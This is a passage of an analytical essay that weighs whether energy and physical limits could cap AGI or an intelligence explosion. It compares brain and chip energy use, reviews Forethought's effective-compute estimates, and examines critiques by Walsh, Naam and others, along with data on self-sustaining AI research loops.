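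The Landauer limit gives a more direct reason to doubt that the Blue Brain simulation does the same amount of computation as a brain. At body temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 12-watt brain can erase no more than 4 × 10^21 bits per second. (Sandberg's ceiling for 20 watts, 1.6 × 10^22, is more than double the correct figure because he uses too small a value for the limit.) The scaled-up simulation would need 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, and each FLOP on an ordinary chip erases several bits. The simulation would therefore perform at least 100 times as many irreversible operations as the brain has the energy for. This is not a proof, because a brain might do some useful processing without erasing information. But much of the simulation's work is probably describing chemistry with numbers, which real cells don't have to do.

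The same method also gives an absurd result when the brain has to imitate a computer. A person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses 200 joules of brain energy, while current AI hardware uses about 10^-12 joules per operation. If imitation were a fair test of efficiency, the chip would be 2 × 10^14 times as efficient as the brain.

Stiefel and Coggan reply to these examples that success in a limited field, such as navigating a maze or writing text, does not equal human intelligence, which must include agency and the ability to adapt. This is a fair objection to generalizing from a sorting program. But they also stipulate that a machine can equal human intelligence only if it performs computations of similar complexity at a similar rate. That makes their conclusion true by definition, whatever the machine can do.

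A more testable version of the claim is that broad intellectual ability requires about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, the peak speed of more than 400 million H100 chips. AI systems already write working programs and solve competition mathematics problems on a tiny fraction of that hardware. At that rate, the 3 × 10^26 FLOP that Sharma estimates for the largest training run of 2026 would equal about 12 minutes of one person's brain activity, which seems implausibly short for learning to write fluently in dozens of languages.

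This does not show that AI can match every human ability with so few resources. Carlsmith reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the brain probably performs some tasks with methods that are close to the most efficient possible and that use most of its resources. Stiefel and Coggan mention building a footpath, which combines planning, tools and awkward materials. Physical skills like this support their argument better than writing or mathematics does.

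### Energy per task

Sharma calculates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware, and says that it outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of hardware at pattern recognition. However, his estimate of the brain's computing rate, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, implies 1 to 100 kilowatts. Either way, the comparison assumes a computing rate for the brain and divides it by the brain's power, rather than measuring how much energy a person and a machine use to finish the same work.

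An AI model's size gives a rough estimate of the energy it uses for written work. A language model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token. If 100 billion parameters are active and the hardware performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, each token takes 0.2 joules. The table shows how long that energy would run a 20-watt brain.

| Work by the AI system | Energy (joules) | Equivalent brain time |
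|---|---|---|
| 1,300 tokens, about 1,000 words | 260 | 13 seconds |
| 100,000 tokens, with long reasoning | 20,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10 million tokens, on a large project | 2 million | 28 hours |

The machine probably uses much less energy than a brain on short texts, since few people can write 1,000 good words in 13 seconds. It may use more than a brain on a long project, where it reads files, tries several approaches and checks its results. The estimate also depends heavily on how well the operator uses the hardware. If a system served one user at a time, it would have to fetch all 100 billion parameters from memory for every token. At 80 picojoules per parameter, fetching alone would take 8 joules, or 40 times the energy in the table.

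Counting only the brain's energy favours the person. A whole body gives off about 130 watts, and total energy use in developed countries is 12.5 kilowatts per person by Chaisson's estimate. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 360 million joules, 180 times as much as the AI system's large project. But a machine that takes over a person's work does not save this energy, because people go on eating and heating their homes. The comparison also assumes that the person and the machine produce equally good results. If a person spends an hour checking the machine's work, that adds 72,000 joules of brain energy, far more than the machine needs to write a short text.

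Training adds a large fixed amount to an AI model's energy use. Sharma estimates that the largest run of 2026 takes about 83 million kilowatt-hours. Raising a person also takes energy, and the total depends on what counts as upbringing.

| Energy counted over 20 years | Kilowatt-hours per person | People for the energy of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only, at 20 watts | 3,500 | 24,000 |
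| Whole body, at an average of 100 watts | 17,500 | 4,700 |
| All energy use in a developed country | 2.2 million | 38 |

One training run therefore uses far more energy than one childhood, even on the broadest count. But an operator can run a trained model on many machines at once, while each person has to grow up separately. Training adds only about 300 joules to each answer if the model produces a trillion answers before its owner replaces it, but about 300 million joules, most of the energy used per answer, if it produces a million.

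Both sides of this comparison are incomplete. The training figure covers only the final run, not failed experiments, earlier models or the manufacture of the chips. The figures for a person leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Both sides also leave out the work of the people whose writing the model and the child learn from.

A neural network can learn faster than a brain without using less energy. Sandberg notes that a neural network could learn to recognise objects in about a week, many months faster than a baby. But a 250-watt chip running for a week uses about 150 million joules, as much as a 10-watt infant brain uses in six months, and in that time the baby also learns to reach, sit up and recognise voices.

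## From a limit on computing to a limit on AGI or the Singularity

Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match one human brain, and a single large data centre could power a machine that fast. On current hardware, 1% of absorbed sunlight would run 1.2 million such machines. The rate implied by Stiefel and Coggan's figures would still allow about 2,900. Premise 4, that the goal lies above the ceiling, therefore fails for AGI unless a machine has to simulate the brain's molecules.

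A Singularity could need much more, because it involves continued growth and not just one working machine. How much more depends on the definition of Singularity.

### Which singularities need energy

Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "singularity" in *Energy requirements of the singularity* and asks what each implies for energy use. The table groups three of them together because his answer is the same for all three.

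| Kind of singularity | Energy it needs |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | May rise, or fall if efficiency improves faster |
| Self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, superintelligence | Unknown |
| Prediction horizon, beyond which people cannot foresee events | No direct connection |
| Phase transition, in which society reorganises itself | Possibly a fixed amount, possibly none in particular |
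| Complexity disaster, a series of ever-faster crises | Rises rapidly |
| Inflexion point, halfway through civilisation's development | None in particular |
| Infinite progress | More than any universe like ours could supply |

Physics rules out only infinite progress. A region's mass and radius limit how much information it can hold, and a civilisation can't spread faster than light. Sandberg calculates that the total information a civilisation holds can therefore grow no faster than the fourth power of time, so doubling the time multiplies the maximum by 16. Exponential growth would eventually exceed this limit.

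A complexity disaster is the kind of singularity that best fits the energy argument. It resembles the city equation of Bettencourt and colleagues, in which growth uses up resources faster and faster until something has to change. But a shortage would be part of such a disaster, so predicting a shortage does not show that this kind of singularity cannot happen.

The energy an intelligence explosion needs depends on how hard it is to find better designs. Finding them might take little computing if a few good insights are enough, but could take a great deal if it requires a huge search through possible designs. Sandberg allows for a "quiet singularity" in which advanced thinking uses very little energy.

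He also considers a singularity that raises Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, in watts per kilogram. A light machine could have an extreme energy rate density without using much power in total, but it would have to stay small. If its surface can shed only so many watts per square metre, doubling the energy rate density halves the largest possible radius, which cuts the mass to an eighth and the total power to a quarter. A machine already at the Landauer limit could then do only a quarter as much computing.

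### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought's note on effective physical limits is the best-known attempt to quantify the room for growth. It measures progress in effective compute. Gains from software, chips and production multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chips | 2 with current technology, 6 near the Landauer limit |
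| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | about 9 more |

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. The chip figures come from the section on the minimum energy for computation, which also showed that reliable switches might lower the 6 orders of magnitude to about 4.5.

In its analysis of production on Earth, Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. If that share grew 100-fold and solar power raised the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold, AI would have 300,000 times as much power as it has now, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. The estimate is based on energy capture and leaves out heat. A 100,000-fold increase would give AI between 3.5 × 10^14 and 10^15 watts. With AI at 10% to 30% of the total, civilisation would use about 3.5 × 10^15 watts.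 If all of that were new heat, it would warm the planet by about 5 degrees. Avoiding this would require giving AI a much larger share of the total or accepting about one order of magnitude less power for AI.

Software is the largest of the Earth-based items and has the weakest derivation. Forethought estimates that a person's brain does 10^24 FLOP of computing while growing up and learning, and assumes that a future model, which it calls GPT-6, would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If the model's computations were as useful as the brain's, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient, so at least five orders of magnitude of improvement should be possible. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because learning could be more efficient than it is in humans. People spend little of their time on focused study, and evolution did not search for the best possible learning method. The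 total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. Sharma puts the largest training run of 2026 at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, only 300 times the 10^24 FLOP estimated for the brain. Using that figure reduces the first part from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.5. The brain estimate also implies about 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years. At 10^16 FLOP/s, the first part shrinks to 1.5 orders, and the total becomes 5.5 to 11.5. The second part, the additional 4 to 10 orders, is a judgement about how much better than a brain a learning system could be, which nobody has measured.

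*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of possible routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence, also suggests that fundamental limits may be well above what practical systems achieve.

### If power stopped growing today

If the power available to AI were frozen, the gains in the table's production row would be lost, but software and chips could still improve. By Forethought's figures, effective compute could still grow by 18 orders of magnitude. With the lowest software figure above, 5.5 orders, and only the 200-fold improvement possible with ordinary silicon, it could grow by about 7.8 orders, or a factor of 60 million. If the world's total electricity were frozen instead, AI could also take a larger share of it. Raising that share 100-fold would add two orders to either estimate.

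A freeze would have a much clearer effect on the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year. With constant power, computing could grow only as fast as chips become more efficient, about 40% a year. Effective compute would then grow about 4.2-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 19 months instead of 11.

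This assumes that software keeps improving at the same rate on a limited supply of computing. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which it could, because better software lets a fixed set of machines do more research, which produces better software. If returns to research are high enough, each doubling comes faster than the last. Otherwise, the doublings slow down.

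The most serious objection is that some algorithms help only on large machines. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, T for training computing and C for capability. The usual model is

C = A × T,

so a thousandfold improvement in A gives a thousandfold improvement in C. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. If both start at 1, improving A a thousandfold on the same hardware then achieves nothing. If chips also become 200 times as efficient, C rises 40,000-fold, compared with 200,000-fold in the usual model.

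They base the alternative on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. If this pattern is unavoidable, a limit on power would also limit the value of better software. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they had ever larger machines to work with. On fixed hardware, they might look for different algorithms.

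### A ceiling does not set the speed

None of these distances tells us how fast AI would cover them. On the logistic curve from the first section, capability A follows

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. At first A is so small that the second term hardly matters, and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the second term cancels the first. The ceiling and the growth rate are separate numbers, and changing one does not change the other.

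The table uses a ceiling of one million times today's capability. Only the initial doubling time differs between rows.

| Initial doubling time | Time to 10% of ceiling | Time to 50% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 1 year | 17 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 10 years | 168 years | 199 years | 266 years |

In every row, growth stays at or above 90% of its initial rate until capability reaches 100,000 times today's level, so the early part of the curve shows little sign of a ceiling.

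An intelligence explosion could also speed up before it slows down. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains this using the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce a better successor. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposes that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point computer speed would be infinite.

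No real process can have a generation time of zero, since building a chip or training a model takes some minimum time. This rules out a mathematical singularity, in which speed becomes infinite, but does little to prevent the kind of Singularity people worry about. If no doubling could take less than a month, speed would still reach a million times its starting level in about five years, compared with 40 years if every doubling took two years.

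The same essay lists several limits that could end the process: those of intelligence itself, intelligence per unit of resources, hardware, algorithms, training data, and whatever system started the loop. An energy shortage directly affects only the second, and better hardware or algorithms can do more with the same energy.

### Walsh's argument from diminishing returns

Some critics, including the computer scientist Toby Walsh, expect progress to stall long before energy runs short. Walsh still predicted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that AI would surpass people within 30 or 40 years of 2016. He doubts only that runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence would follow.

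Walsh points out that a machine could improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. If it starts at 1 and each generation gains half as much as the one before, its intelligence is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...,

which never exceeds 2. Unlimited electricity would not change this.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which eventually passes any number. This shows that Walsh's conclusion does not follow from diminishing returns alone. But the series takes 12,367 terms to reach 10. At one generation a day, a machine would need about 34 years to become ten times as intelligent and some 750,000 years to become twenty times as intelligent. Yampolskiy's reply therefore helps the case for an explosion only if later generations arrive much faster or the gains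 stop shrinking. He suggests that the gains might stop shrinking, because a more intelligent system could make more important discoveries.

Walsh also argues that intelligence itself may have limits. Some could come from physics, such as the speed of light, and others could emerge from complexity, just as brain size seems to limit how many stable relationships a person can maintain. He admits that nothing suggests human intelligence is close to a limit, but sees little reason to think the limit is far above it. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. Neither has evidence of where the limits are. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and get their energy from food, which gives some reason to think that larger minds with more energy could do more.

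Yampolskiy thinks Walsh's strongest argument is that skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself. A person can learn chess more easily than learn how to learn. Walsh supported this in 2016 by observing that better speech and image recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning, since people had made all the improvements. That evidence is now out of date, because AI systems write much of the code used in AI research. It is still uncertain how much their work speeds up the research.

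### Naam's argument from difficulty

The novelist Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of designing a mind rises faster than intelligence does. He makes the case in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog (Hertling 2014, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*). The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes both posts at length and answers them in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Suppose that the difficulty of designing an AI rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can solve a problem twice as hard, so it can design a successor with only √2, or 1.41, times the team's intelligence. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Each generation would therefore be less intelligent than its designer, and Naam concludes that the process never reaches "escape velocity".

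Gwern points out that the AI could "design" a successor with 100% of its intelligence by copying itself. The sensible question is how much work the next improvement takes. Naam's second post comes closer to addressing this question by presenting several growth curves, most of which level off, but Gwern objects that the curves are based on a fixed amount of computing.

A small model shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes total work of I², and that research proceeds at a rate proportional to I and to the amount of computing N:

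d(I²)/dt = c × N × I, so dI/dt = cN/2.

If the amount of computing N stays constant, intelligence I rises linearly, so it keeps growing without accelerating. If N doubles every year, I soon does too. If the work instead rises as the cube of intelligence, I grows as the square root of N, and doubling intelligence takes four times the computing.

A limit on energy would have the greatest effect if Naam is right about difficulty. Exponential growth in intelligence would then need exponential growth in computing, which a planet cannot supply for long. The limit would slow the growth of intelligence from exponential to linear, but it would not set a maximum level of machine intelligence.

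Gwern also doubts that a problem's difficulty is much of a guide to the consequences of solving it slightly better. A chess program rated 3358 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. Ignoring draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although each added neuron probably helped less than the one before, humans came to control the planet.

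Many hard problems also have approximate solutions that are good enough. For example, finding the exact shortest route through a set of cities quickly becomes too hard as the number of cities grows, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the best possible one. These replies show that difficulty alone does not make AI weak, but not that self-improvement is fast. Hertling, who also disagrees with Naam, compares the whole question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer is a product of many uncertain probabilities.

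### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow the understanding of human cognition and so delay the Singularity.

The complexity brake concerns how hard a subject is to understand, so despite its name it has little to do with premise 1, which concerns the power a system needs to keep running. For example, a complete theory of the brain might take a thousand years to work out and still be short enough to fit in a book.

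The success of language models weakens the part of the argument about cognition, since engineers built them without first understanding how people think. The general claim about research is harder to dismiss. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity fell across many industries while the amount of research rose. It also gives the main reply, that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, if the supply of work grows fast enough.

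For example, suppose each doubling of capability takes 50% more research than the last, but total research effort doubles every year. Doublings would then settle at one every seven months. If effort grew by only 20% a year, doublings would come every 27 months. Large numbers of AIs doing research could raise total effort quickly, but they would need computers to run on, so a limit on power could eventually strengthen Allen's brake.

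### Low returns and ecological limits

The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* most directly links slow gains in intelligence to energy use. Its example is a machine that runs on one kilowatt and has an intelligence of 200 points, but might need ten times the power to gain a few more. If we assume five points per tenfold increase in power, a gigawatt would raise the machine's intelligence to only 230.

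Commenters on the post replied that ten doublings beyond human ability would already be a Singularity. Whether that is true depends on what doubles. Ten doublings of computing add only 15 points to the imaginary machine's score, but a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would transform research even at the same score. One commenter also argued that a computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage in many countries. Such a computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs $20 an hour, more than nearly every minimum wage. The argument does work for a computer 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, which would cost $2 an hour.

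Kent Peacock raises a different, ecological objection in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*. He thinks that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of species and technology's dependence on healthy ecosystems. Yampolskiy and Gwern do not address this objection, and their replies would not answer it, because a collapsing economy could stop building computers even if physics allowed much better ones.

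Peacock's argument depends heavily on timing, because ecological damage would have to disrupt chip factories and power grids before AI reached the level in question. AI has been advancing over years, while most forecasts of severe ecological damage concern decades. The argument also doesn't set an upper limit on computing, since a society that protected its ecosystems could continue building computers. Peacock wants work on information technology to continue, and he mainly warns against relying on hypothetical advances in AI to solve environmental problems.

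### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers now have data on several parts of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The table gives the annual gain in training efficiency and how long it would take, at that rate, to use up Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

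| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Years to gain 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 68 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 30 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 25 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 22 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 12 |

These gains come without more power, and often with less. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of human work. A 33-fold speedup takes about 350 successive 1% speedups, or 5,600 hours, roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

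METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. A burst of automated progress will soon end if better agents can reach only slightly higher branches, but it may continue if each new model can reach much higher ones.

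### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in computing or the number of human researchers, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". Their answer depends on how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Tenfold more effective compute adds about 15 points, so one point takes about 15% more effective compute. They estimate that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. If a model one point better than its predecessor raises research effort by 15%, the resulting efficiency gain adds another point, which raises effort by 15% again. Progress accelerates if each point raises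 effort by more than 15%, while below that threshold each turn of the loop contributes less than the last.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have to be more than ninefold to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers' work is only one part of research.

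The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It falls if algorithms improve faster for the same growth in research inputs. If the threefold annual gain is replaced with the other values in the table, the threshold ranges from about 42% for a gain of 1.5 times to 7% for a gain of 10 times. With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. The inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

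The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest value may be higher. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Two of the paper's nine economists write in METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop was probably not sustaining itself on average, but it seems to have been getting stronger.

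### Where energy enters the loop

The 15% threshold applies with computing held constant. If AI research passes it, progress can accelerate on existing machines, and more power would only make it faster. Energy limits would then matter mainly after most of the possible improvements to software and chips had been made.

If the loop stays below the threshold, AI progress depends on people adding more researchers, chips and power. Energy matters more in that case, but there is no runaway growth for an energy limit to stop. The annual growth factor for training computing has been three times that for chip efficiency, so the energy used for the largest runs has to rise about threefold a year. When that becomes unaffordable, progress slows towards the pace of better algorithms and chips.

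An economic loop falls between these cases. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop alone could not. A ceiling on power would break it because more money could no longer buy more computing. Other limits, such as a shortage of capital, a lack of good training data or public opposition, may break it sooner. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

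A limit on energy could also weaken the research loop, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share a fixed number of chips, most might spend their time waiting for results. Better judgement about which experiments to run could make up for some of the shortage. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.
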